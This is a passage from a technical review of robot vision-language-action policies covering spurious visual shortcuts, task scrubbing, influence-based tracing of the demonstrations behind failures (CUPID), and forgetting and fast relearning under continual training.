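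To find where the movement comes from, the researchers recorded activations from two late layers of Pi0.5's action expert during one task, then wrote them over the activations in the same layers while the policy was given a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm's movements followed the recorded task. On a real arm, the same swap reproduced the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs. They conclude that the action expert replays movements tied to fixed coordinates, while the vision-language part selects which one.

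This shows that the coordinates are in the action pathway, but it is weaker evidence about what goes wrong in normal use. The two layers are near the end of an 18-layer network, so overwriting them replaces much of what determines the movement. Without the intervention, the real arm went to the displaced object.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tests the normal computation more directly. In Pi0.5, the action expert can read the instruction's words directly, or it can read image positions that have taken up the object's name. The study moved the target object in 200 episodes, and the arm reached it in 29. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the policy did use its visual grounding, but the direct route usually overrode it. This shortcut goes from the words to a habitual movement rather than from the scene to a task, so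 checking only for misleading scenery would miss it. Even with the direct route blocked, the arm failed to reach the object in most episodes, so that route can't be the whole problem.

The most relevant result for robots that keep learning comes from Jiang and colleagues, who compared Pi0.5 before and after fine-tuning. They fitted probes for the requested object to both versions, and both sets of probes scored close to 100%. They then split the activations of both versions into 12 shared components and calculated how much of each component's variation only the object could explain, and how much only the scene could. At every layer they analysed from the second onward, fine-tuning made all 12 components depend more on the scene and less on the object. Someone who only reran the probes after fine-tuning would have missed this shift, though Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it caused the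 failures.

The direct way to check a policy after an update is therefore to repeat the target swaps. Checking only whether the predicted actions change isn't enough, because Jiang and colleagues found that new instructions changed the policies' intermediate predictions without reliably redirecting the arms.

### Training against the visual cue

Xing and colleagues treat shortcuts mainly as a property of the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, show that the network matters too. They trained several VLAs on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each with its own camera angle, and swapped the angles in testing. When the angles differed most, Pi0 went for the wrong bowl in 99% of swapped trials, while the much smaller SmolVLA never did. But SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of those trials, so it avoided the shortcut but usually failed the task.

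They also developed a measure that needs no robot runs, the action margin:

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the final representation used to produce the action when the instruction and camera angle conflict. The vector $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average representation for the training pair with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for the pair with the same angle. If $h$ is 4 units from $c_{\text{task}}$ and 1 unit from $c_{\text{cue}}$, and the averages are 4 units apart, then $m = 0.75$, which suggests a shortcut. Across 21 combinations of model and camera setting, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the actual shortcut rate. The margin compares two candidate causes at the point where the action forms, which an ordinary probe score does not do, but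 researchers have to know which cue to test.

Gerigk and colleagues then blocked the action positions from reading the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. Visual information moved the action representation towards the cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, language moved it back in later layers, but in the shortcut-prone models this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that learns to predict the task from the image vectors before they enter the backbone. The total loss is

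$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

The classifier's weights change to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$. The gradient's sign flips before it reaches the image pathway, so that pathway's weights change to raise the same loss. The visual cues to the task keep shifting during training, and the instruction becomes a more stable cue. The table gives averages over three training runs, in percent.

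| Policy | Success with swapped angles, before → after | Followed the cue, before → after | Success with training angles, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| Pi0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| Pi0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Scrubbing was least reliable on Pi0.5, where it worked in two of three runs. In the third, the policy still followed the cue about 90% of the time. In a test on a real two-armed robot, the training data paired each task with a cup colour and a background. Scrubbing raised success on mismatched trials from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for a variant with an older backbone. These results come from one training run per condition.

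Some of these gains are probably overstated, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the weight $w$ partly based on success in the swapped conditions. An operator who doesn't know the cue couldn't tune $w$ this way. The method also needs task labels, and the experiments involved at most two tasks at once.

After scrubbing, new linear probes could still identify the task from the image vectors. A probe can therefore also raise a false alarm by detecting a cue that the policy no longer uses. But the cue remains available to later training, so the shortcut might return if an operator later updates the policy without scrubbing it again, though these experiments did not test that.

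Another result shows the risk of using internal measures as targets. When Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image directly, their measure of how much language steers the action rose above 90% in every model they evaluated. But Pi0 still followed the cue in 68% of swapped trials, and Pi0.5 in 79%.

Wu and colleagues' method leaves the weights alone. At each step it runs the policy a second time with the target object masked out of the image, and favours actions that become less likely without the object:

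$$\pi^{*}(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid \hat{o})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\hat{o}$ is the masked observation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Over nine simulated tasks, average success rose from 63.9% to 69.6% for Pi0 and from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA. The shortcut stays in the network, so the correction has to run at every step for as long as the robot works.

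### What a success filter does to a cue

Many learning robots, including the 96-robot fleet, imitate only their successful attempts, which can strengthen a shortcut. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts. In 80 of them a cue agrees with the task, and the robot succeeds 90% of the time. In the other 20 the cue conflicts with the task, and the robot succeeds 30% of the time.

| | All attempts | Successes kept | Failures discarded |
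|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the task | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Cue disagrees | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Share in agreement | 80% | 92% | 36% |

The filter makes the cue look more reliable than it is, even though every label is correct. It multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the two success rates, $0.9/0.3 = 3$, which raises them from 4:1 to 12:1.

The cue still agrees in 80% of the next round of attempts, because the filter doesn't change how often it agrees in the world. The bias grows only if training widens the gap between the success rates in the two situations. If the robot came to succeed in 95% of attempts where the cue agrees and 10% of those where it doesn't, the cue would agree in 97% of the next batch of successes. If the robot became equally good in both situations, the filter would add no bias. Mixing in old data reduces the bias. If half of each training batch came from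 stored data with 80% agreement and half from successes with 92%, the overall share would be 86%.

The discarded failures contain 14 of the 22 cases that count against the cue. A method that also learns from failures, like the critic in the 16-robot fleet, can use them to lower the value it assigns to actions that follow the cue and fail. This helps only if the feedback is sound. *CriticHack* (2026) trained policies with different rewards, then tested them on a real arm they had not trained on. Under a visual reward model called Robometer, the success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but failures involving the wrong object also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. Under a reward for completing the task, success reached 20.0% and wrong-object failures were 10.0%. Tracking only the success rate would have missed the rise in wrong-object failures under Robometer.

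Human corrections work differently, because they turn failures into successes. If people rescued all 22 failed attempts in the example, agreement in the kept data would fall back to 80%, but no lower. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that these corrections cover only one policy's states and mistakes, and may not carry over when the policy changes.

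They instead collect difficult cases on purpose. While one person steers the robot through a task, another disturbs the scene, for example by taking a packed item back out, and the first continues without a reset. In simulated packing, Pi0.5 succeeded in 69.7% of trials after training on these data, compared with 54.7% after ordinary demonstrations. Policies then learned online from their own successes, mixed with earlier data. Those that started with the disturbed demonstrations needed fewer attempts to collect successes and reached higher success rates. In the example, raising success in the disagreeing cases from 30% to 60% would lower the share of agreeing cases among the kept attempts from 92% to 86%. But the disturbances were meant to create physically difficult situations, and they weaken a misleading cue only if they happen to break its link to the task.

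Rebalancing can lower agreement further than corrections can. Giving each of the 6 disagreeing successes 12 times the weight of the others would bring agreement down to 50%, but training would then rely heavily on six recordings. Operators can rebalance directly only when they know the cue. Otherwise, they first have to find the demonstrations responsible, as *CUPID* (2025) did in a bookshelf task, where removing half the demonstrations raised success from 44% to 84%.

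## Tracing a shortcut to the demonstrations that taught it

Influence estimation can help an operator who doesn't know which cue a policy relies on. It estimates which training demonstrations made the robot's successes and failures more likely. *CUPID* adapts this idea to robot policies. In its bookshelf task, the researchers deliberately planted a shortcut, so they knew which demonstrations the method should find.

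### The bookshelf experiment

A robot arm had to pull a target book off a shelf. A horizontal pull worked if the book was alone, but if another book lay on top, the arm had to pull vertically so that the upper book didn't fall. The researchers recorded 120 demonstrations.

| Target book | Background | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Under another book | White | Vertical | 20 |
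| Under another book | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

The two pulls are equally common, and every demonstration is correct. But a policy that ignored the books and pulled horizontally whenever the background was white would match 100 of the 120 recordings.

The researchers trained a diffusion policy on this task alone. Like Pi0's action expert, it turns noise into actions. In testing, they kept the background white and varied the irrelevant books. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally even when a book was stacked on top, and the stacked book fell. The researchers then used CUPID to remove half of the training demonstrations and trained a new policy on the rest. The new policy succeeded in 84% of trials. Each policy had 25 trials, according to the *CUPID* project page, so they succeeded 11 and 21 times. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though either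 rate could be off by ten points or more.

The method traced the shortcut mostly to recordings of horizontal pulls against a white background. Removing 40 of those 60 recordings would have left 20 of each pull against white, so a white background would no longer have favoured either one. But removing horizontal pulls also makes vertical pulls more common overall, so part of the gain could come from a general preference for pulling vertically. Testing the same shelf against both backgrounds would distinguish between these explanations.

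Demo-SCORE, an earlier and simpler method, failed here. It trains a classifier to distinguish the situations in failed runs from those in successful ones, then discards demonstrations that resemble the failures. The classifier appears to have associated failure with the stacked book, because the book was visible when the robot failed. Discarding demonstrations with stacked books would strengthen the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls.

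### From failed runs to a score for each demonstration

CUPID gives each run a return $R$ of 1 for success and $-1$ for failure. The expected return $J$ is the average over many runs, so a policy that succeeds 44% of the time has $J = 0.44 - 0.56 = -0.12$. The goal is to estimate how $J$ would change if training had left out a given demonstration $\xi$. Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would take a great deal of computation, and 25 trials would be too few to reliably detect the effect of a single demonstration.

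An influence function estimates the answer without retraining. It gives the demonstration a tiny extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss and calculates how fast $J$ would change:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \left.\frac{dJ}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta J^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$ measures how the demonstration's loss changes with the policy's weights $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss, which determines how far the weights would move before the rising loss on the other demonstrations stopped them. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ converts that movement into a change in expected return.

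Suppose these three quantities are $-2$, 4 and 0.6 for an invented policy with a single weight. Then $\Psi = -0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-2) = 0.3$. Removing one of 100 demonstrations corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/100$, so $J$ would fall by about 0.003, or 0.15 percentage points of success.

Nobody can calculate $\nabla_\theta J$ directly, because it depends on how real books slide and fall. CUPID estimates it from runs of the policy, using a standard result from reinforcement learning. The score becomes

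$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(o',a') \in \tau}\; \sum_{(o,a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\big((o',a'),(o,a)\big)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a run of $T$ steps and $\Psi_a$ estimates how much training on action $a$ at observation $o$ raises the (log) probability of action $a'$ at observation $o'$. A demonstration gains credit for promoting the actions in successful runs and loses it for promoting those in failed runs. A horizontal pull against white therefore scores badly if it made the policy pull horizontally under a stacked book.

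The operator can filter existing data by removing the $k$ demonstrations with the lowest scores and retraining. She can also score new recordings before they enter training and add only the $k$ highest, but in both cases she has to choose $k$ herself.

### How approximate the scores are

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the change in weighting is tiny. *TUCO* (2026), which uses influence functions to choose simulated demonstrations for robot training, likewise defines the effect for a minimum close to the current weights. Removing half the data violates the assumption of a tiny change. CUPID also adds up individual scores as if demonstrations didn't interact, but two near-duplicates may each look dispensable even though the policy needs one of them.

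$H$ is far too large to compute exactly, so CUPID compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection and approximates the curvature from those. A diffusion policy also has no convenient formula for the probability of an action, so CUPID first used the policy's training loss instead. The demonstrations this picked out rarely resembled the runs they were supposed to explain. CUPID then switched to the squared size of the network's noise prediction, largely because earlier work on image generators had found that this measure predicted the effect of removing data better than the loss did.

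Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. *ATHENA* (2026) proposes a faster version for robots that learn several tasks. The method also needed 25 to 50 runs to produce a stable ranking on two simulated tasks, and 50 to 100 on a harder task with two arms.

The scores are therefore best treated as predictions. The causal evidence comes from retraining, which tests the selected demonstrations together and so doesn't validate the score of any one of them.

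### Where removing data helps

The strongest result besides the bookshelf comes from a task where the arm had to tuck a box under a shelf. Of 120 demonstrations, 80 slid the box into place and 40 picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the box, which the camera couldn't show and which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the box and always failed. Policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Demo-SCORE couldn't be used because it needs some successful runs to compare with the failures.

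In a knot-tying task with 160 demonstrations of mixed quality, CUPID raised the success rate by 38%, averaged over filtering and selection. Adding a measure of how clean each demonstration looked improved the results further. The same measure made results worse in the box and bookshelf tasks, because the smoother demonstrations taught the brittle behavior.

Filtering demonstrations doesn't always help. In simulation, a lifting task needed only about 15% of the demonstrations for the best performance, while removing almost any demonstration lowered performance on a task called Square. On the two-armed task, a policy trained on less than a third of the 300 demonstrations beat the official diffusion policy, which has ten times as many parameters.

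Data that CUPID selected for the small policies also improved Pi0 on the knot and box tasks. This is encouraging for larger models, since an operator could do the compute-heavy scoring on a small policy. But the researchers didn't run Pi0 on the bookshelf task, so the result on the planted background shortcut covers only the small policies.

### When the data keep arriving

CUPID explains one policy using a fixed dataset, but a learning fleet's policy and data keep changing. It calculates each score from one version's gradients and runs, so the score may be wrong for a version released an hour later.

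The old data may also be gone. An operator who keeps only a small sample of each task's data for replay can't calculate gradients for the rest. She could keep the 4,000-number summaries after deleting the videos, but those were calculated using the old weights.

Even when all the training data is available, ordinary influence functions don't account for when the policy was trained on each demonstration. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points this out for models trained on one dataset and then another, such as in continual learning. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) adds that scores computed from the final model can't separate an example's contribution in pretraining from its contribution in fine-tuning.

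Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0. An update on demonstration A moves the weight halfway to 1, and an update on demonstration B moves it halfway to $-1$. After one update on each, the weight is $-0.25$ if A came first and $0.25$ if B came first, so the order of the demonstrations matters.

| Order | Final weight | Final weight without A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
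| B, then A | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

Demonstration A has three times the effect when it comes last, because no later update reduces it. An influence function at the joint minimum, where the weight is 0, would give A the same score in both cases.

Trajectory-based attribution takes the order into account. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) defines the exact effect of removing an example $z^*$ from one update as

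$$\ell(\theta'_{T,z^*}, z^{\text{val}}) - \ell(\theta_T, z^{\text{val}})$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the final set of weights, $\theta'_{T,z^*}$ is the weights training would have reached without $z^*$ in that update, and $z^{\text{val}}$ is a test example. Practical methods approximate this difference by following a small change through all the later updates. For a robot, the operator would have to log the batch order and save enough training states to reconstruct those updates. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) runs its retraining checks from a stored optimizer state with the same data order, and finds that the validity of the scores still depends on the training recipe.

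This leaves out the feedback from the robot's behavior to its data. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two questions about an observation that changed a learner:

$$\Delta_{\text{replay}} = F(\theta'(z)) - F(\theta(z))$$

$$\Delta_{\text{intervention}} = \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim Q'}\big[F(\theta'(z'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[F(\theta(z))\big]$$

$F$ is final performance, $z$ is the data collected after the observation, and $\theta(z)$ is the resulting weights. The prime marks the alternative in which the learner doesn't update on the observation. Replay keeps the later data unchanged, whereas intervention lets the altered learner collect its own data, which changes the data distribution from $Q$ to $Q'$.

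The two can have opposite signs, as Rege shows for a simple learner choosing between two options. Something similar could happen in a fleet. Suppose a bad recording makes a robot topple books, and a supervisor responds with ten corrections that teach it to pull properly. A replay without the recording still includes the ten corrections, so the recording looks purely harmful. But without it, the robot might never have failed in front of the supervisor, and nobody would have recorded the corrections.

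Rege proves that replay information can't recover the intervention effect in general. Logged data are enough in the special case where the learner affects later data only through known action probabilities and the original learner had some chance of taking the actions the altered one would take. A fleet running Pi0 would struggle to meet these conditions, since even the action probabilities are awkward to compute.

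Rege's survey of related work includes attribution methods for reinforcement learning, some of which follow effects over a short window of recent experience. None of the works discussed here tests sequential attribution on a robot policy that learns during deployment, so its accuracy there is unknown.

Batch releases would make the problem more manageable, because an operator could score the new recordings before training each candidate on them. *CUPID* tested this kind of selection in only one round, not over a long series of releases. Deleting a harmful recording from the buffer wouldn't undo the updates it has already caused. *CUPID*'s improved policies came from retraining on the selected data, and a fleet that only continues training its current policy doesn't do this.

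### Reading the data and reading the activations

Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents CUPID as a form of policy interpretability. CUPID explains where a failure probably came from, but its output is a ranked list of recordings, and a person still has to watch them and notice the white background. The list doesn't show where the network encodes the background or whether the retrained policy has stopped using it.

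Reading activations has the opposite weakness. A researcher could find a direction that tracks background colour and change it to see whether the pull changes. This would show whether the policy uses background colour, but not which recordings taught it to.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) connects the two approaches. It trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature can cover several dimensions instead of a single direction. One feature in Pi0.5 was active in 56 of 81 moments when a robot was recovering from a failed grasp, and in none of 25 successful grasps. The same feature appeared in 6.5% of episodes in the DROID dataset. The study then fine-tuned Pi0.5 again from its base version, ignoring the action loss on the stretches where the feature was active, which made up 1.38% of the action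 data.

To test recovery, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long it took to reopen. The table below gives the average reopening time over 15 trials per policy, along with success in 20 undisturbed trials.

| How they chose the data to ignore | Seconds to reopen | Undisturbed success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ignored | 3.13 | 90% |
| At random | 4.34 | 100% |
| By influence, adapted from CUPID | 5.74 | 100% |
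| By the recovery feature | 12.93 | 100% |

The paper's text gives different figures for the feature-based method, a rise from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. All the policies also shared one random seed. Still, the data identified using the feature mattered for this behavior, while the influence scores did little better than chance.

The two methods chose stretches that hardly overlapped (about 2% of their combined frames). This is a poor result for influence estimation on a large model, but it does not directly test CUPID. CUPID ranks whole demonstrations by their effect on task success, whereas the researchers here looked for frames that promoted one behavior they had already labelled.

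The need for that labelling is also the main limit of the feature-based search. The search worked because the researchers knew they were looking for recovery and had examples of it. In the box task, an operator would have known only that the robot kept failing, and no frame showed the cause. CUPID could still use those failures to shift the data away from sliding.

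## Skills that look forgotten but remain in the network

A robot that fails a task it could do before retraining may still have much of the skill in its network. Operators can miss this because they usually judge a retrained policy by running it and counting successes. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (March 2026), Huihan Liu and colleagues found that Pi0 could regain a lost skill with about a tenth of the training it had first needed, which suggests that the network had kept much of the skill.

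### Ten tasks, one after another

The team trained two VLAs, Pi0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, on the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite in sequence, and did the same with three small policies. The small policies had 15 to 26 million parameters, compared with about 3 billion for each VLA, and learned from scratch except for a frozen text encoder.

The table gives negative backward transfer (the average drop in success on earlier tasks) for different amounts of experience replay, averaged over LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal.

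| Policy | 1,000 stored samples per task (about 20%) | 100 samples (2%) | 10 samples (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Small transformer | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

With 100 samples per task, the VLAs forgot far less than the small policies, but that amount isn't always enough. On LIBERO-10, whose tasks differ more from one another, it left GR00T with a score of 0.53. The choice of samples also matters, because random sampling captures few frames from short but decisive phases of a task. *PHASER* (2026) stores every phase equally and replays the phases at greatest risk most often, and it reports up to 31% higher success with the same amount of memory.

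Without replay, the VLAs lost most of what they had learned. Pi0 scored 0.70 on LIBERO-Object and 0.56 on LIBERO-10, and GR00T scored about 0.75 on both. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, barely helped. The resistance to forgetting in the paper's title therefore depends on continuing to train the policy on some old data.

The raw scores can also mislead when policies start from different levels. With ten samples on LIBERO-10, GR00T scored 0.77 and the small transformer only 0.34, but GR00T had succeeded in 85% of attempts right after learning a task and the transformer in 37%. Huihan Liu and colleagues therefore propose dividing each drop by the starting success rate:

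$$\mathrm{NBT}^{\text{norm}}_i = \frac{1}{K-i}\sum_{k=i+1}^{K}\frac{s_{i,i} - s_{k,i}}{s_{i,i}}$$

In the earlier example, where success on the bowl task falls from 80% to 60% and then 40%, the ordinary forgetting score is 0.3 and the normalised score is $(0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375$. Complete forgetting always gives a normalised score of 1. We can estimate the normalised score for LIBERO-10 by dividing the average drop by the average starting success rate. This gives about 0.90 for GR00T and 0.92 for the transformer, so both had lost nearly all of their starting performance.

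Pretraining explains only part of the VLAs' advantage. A Pi0 that started from random weights also forgot nothing on average with 1,000 samples per task, although it succeeded in only 66% of attempts after learning, compared with 86% for the fully pretrained version. Pretraining clearly improved retention only when there was little replay. Size also helps, since larger Pi0 variants without pretraining forgot less than smaller ones.

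### Swapping parts of the network

To find out where the forgetting happens, the team saved Pi0 after task $k$ and again after task $k+1$. They used only ten replay samples per task so that there would be plenty of forgetting to study. They then combined the language backbone saved after task $k+1$ with the action expert saved after task $k$, and tested this hybrid on task $k$. They also tested the old backbone with the new action expert.

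Both hybrids performed worse than the policy saved after task $k$ and better than the one saved after task $k+1$. In all four suites, swapping in the newer backbone lowered performance more than swapping in the newer action expert. The backbone swap lowered performance most on LIBERO-10, which has the most varied scenes. The action-expert swap had little effect on LIBERO-Object, where the robot always picks up a grocery item and puts it in a basket.

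Huihan Liu and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between the backbone and the old action expert. In their view, training on the next task changes how the backbone encodes a scene, but the old action expert is still fitted to the old encoding. For example, suppose the backbone used to represent "bowl on the left" with a positive number along some direction, and an update flips the sign. The backbone still encodes the bowl's position, but the old action expert sends the arm to the right.

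The swap can't confirm this reading by itself, since a backbone that had lost the bowl's position altogether would also make the hybrid fail. The training recipe may also have favoured the result. The team trained all the weights of Pi0's image encoder, but used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for the language model and the action expert. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction made of two much smaller matrices:

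$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Part of the backbone was therefore freer to change than the action expert was.

The team froze GR00T's whole backbone and trained only its action head, but without replay GR00T still forgot about as much as Pi0, or more. All of that forgetting must have come from the action head. The backbone is the main source of forgetting for Pi0 under this recipe, but that doesn't make it the main source in every VLA. Ruiz and colleagues found most representational drift in the multimodal and action-expert layers. On this evidence, freezing the backbone, as the 16-robot fleet does, would not prevent forgetting without the old data that the fleet mixes in.

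### Relearning in a fraction of the time

The next experiment tested whether the backbone had kept anything useful. The team started with the backbone as it was after task $k+1$, retrained on task $k$ with the full original dataset, and counted the steps until success returned to its earlier peak. The table gives this count as a percentage of the original training.

| Suite | Pi0 | Small transformer |
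|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 6.6% | 136% |
| LIBERO-Object | 6.7% | 180% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 6.2% | 33% |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.5% | 187% |

Pi0 needed roughly 620 to 1,050 steps to recover, compared with 10,000 steps per task in the original training. With eight samples per step, that is about one or two passes through the task's data. The small transformer usually had to relearn from scratch, and on three suites it took longer than the first time.

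The result is good evidence that Pi0 kept something that made relearning fast, but it doesn't establish that this was the old skill. By the second round, Pi0 had also practised another task from the same suite, and some of that practice may have carried over. The small transformer had practised the same way and gained little, but a pretrained model may be better at transferring what it learns. A cleaner comparison would use a Pi0 that went through the same sequence without seeing task $k$. The team also inferred the retained knowledge from the speed of relearning and did not examine the activations.

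*Beyond Expert Replay* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another way a skill can seem lost. When VLAs had little replay data, an old instruction could trigger a competing goal that the robot had learned later. A robot that puts the bowl on the stove when told to put it on the plate fails the test for the old task, but it may still be able to make the old movement. In such a case, the link between the instruction and the goal has changed.

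### What a failed test can support

Suppose an operator wants a care robot to stop opening a medicine cabinet, so she trains it on other tasks until it fails to open the cabinet in all 50 trials. She can report that this version of the policy doesn't open the cabinet under the conditions she tested, but the trials don't show that it can't.

The difference matters when the robot keeps learning. The 96-robot fleet sent out new weights every 500 training steps. If its policy relearned as fast as Pi0 did in simulation, the skill could be back by the second or third release, roughly an hour after her test. The fleet's tasks and training settings differ from those in the experiment, so the real time could be quite different. Relearning would also require recordings of the cabinet in the training data, but a shared buffer that keeps old successes could easily contain some.

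Huihan Liu and colleagues saw partial recoveries during ordinary sequential training. With ten stored samples per task, Pi0's success on some early LIBERO-Object tasks dropped and later rose again while the model was learning new ones. But nobody has shown that a skill generally returns after training on unrelated tasks.

A better test of whether the skill is gone would include relearning. The operator could briefly train a copy of the policy on the cabinet task, along with a similar policy that had never learned it. If the copy improved much faster, she would have reason to think part of the skill remained. If both were equally slow, her claim that the skill is gone would be stronger, though another training method might still recover it. A practical drawback is that she has to keep or record demonstrations of the behavior she wants to remove.

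Fast relearning helps when the loss was accidental, because an operator who has kept the demonstrations can repair the policy with little retraining. The operator then has to check more than the usual success rate, because Ruiz and colleagues found that a policy can show near-zero forgetting and still become less robust to unfamiliar conditions.

### How much do VLAs forget?

Two other studies seem to contradict each other. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, March 2026) trained VLAs on one simulated task after another by reinforcement learning, without replay, and found almost no forgetting. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, May 2026) trained Pi0.5 on demonstrations from real arms and found severe forgetting. The real-arm tasks included stacking bowls, folding towels and packing a bag, and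 evaluators gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100.

The table compares these results with those of Huihan Liu and colleagues. The last column gives the drop in performance on earlier tasks, in percentage points or, for the real arms, in score points. A negative number means performance improved.

| Study | Training | Replay | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huihan Liu and colleagues, simulation | Supervised | None | 56 to 76 |
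| Huihan Liu and colleagues, simulation | Supervised | 1,000 samples per task | −7 to 6 |
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | Reinforcement learning | None | −2.4 to 1.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | Supervised | None | 79 |
| Zhu and colleagues, real arms | Supervised | None | 69 and 81 |
| Zhu and colleagues, real arms | Supervised | Small buffer, used in 20% of steps | −1.9 and −1.5 |

Huihan Liu and colleagues average the drop in performance over all later checkpoints, while the other two teams measure it only at the last one. The bowl task that fell from 80% to 60% and then 40% would count as a drop of 30 points by the first method and 40 by the second.

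Even so, sorting the rows by training method removes most of the disagreement. Supervised training without replay caused severe forgetting in all three studies, and replay prevented most of it in simulation and on real arms. Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, also found catastrophic forgetting when they fine-tuned a VLA only on new demonstrations of recovering from difficult situations. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real-world data cause more forgetting than simulated benchmarks had suggested, but the performance drops they measured without replay are close to those in simulation. Reinforcement learning's strong results without old data still need explaining.

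Hu and colleagues' explanation, which draws on research with language models, starts from the two training gradients:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)\big], \qquad \nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{Adv}(o,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)\big]$$

Supervised training makes the actions in a dataset $D$ more likely, even if the policy previously gave them very low probability. On-policy reinforcement learning instead trains on actions sampled from the policy itself. The advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}$, is positive for an action that turned out better than average and negative for one that turned out worse.

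A policy choosing between two actions might give the right one a probability of only 1%. Training on a demonstration of the right action then raises its logit (its score inside the network) with a gradient of 0.99. If the right action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, a plain reinforcement-learning update has an average gradient of $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, because the policy tries the right action only about once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore moves the policy away from its earlier behavior more gradually, which tends to preserve old skills.

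Reinforcement learning alone didn't prevent forgetting. When Hu and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the drop rose from 0.3 to 40.9 points. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter VLA with a 12-million-parameter network, the drop was only 11.4 points, but average success fell from 67% before training to 13% at the end. The small network had lost most of its ability on later tasks before it was trained on them, so it had little left to forget by this measure.

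Their method also needs a policy that can already do the task some of the time, since an attempt earns a reward only if it succeeds. On the LIBERO suites, the policies started with success rates of 56% to 83%, and Hu and colleagues chose tasks that were neither too hard nor nearly solved. Training usually took 10,240 attempts per task, slightly more than the 96-robot fleet collected in its phone-packaging run. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always protect old skills. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting under sequential reinforcement learning in vision-language models, though it did not test robots.

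Zhu and colleagues raise three objections to the simulated studies: the tasks are too similar, the VLAs' pretraining data may have included the benchmark, and the earlier teams scaled the robot's actions using statistics from tasks it had yet to learn. The pretraining objection is weaker for the results with plenty of replay, because a Pi0 with no robot pretraining also forgot almost nothing with 1,000 replay samples per task.

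Task similarity could affect retention, but the real arms were not obviously worse at retaining skills. With the smallest buffer, which kept one episode per single-arm task, performance fell by only 9 points on average. An episode contains many more frames than the ten samples in the smallest simulated buffer, so the two can't be compared directly. Retention also depended on how often training used the buffer. With replay in 5% of steps, performance still fell by 21 points. Raising that to 50% improved performance on the old tasks by about 9 points but made new ones harder to learn.

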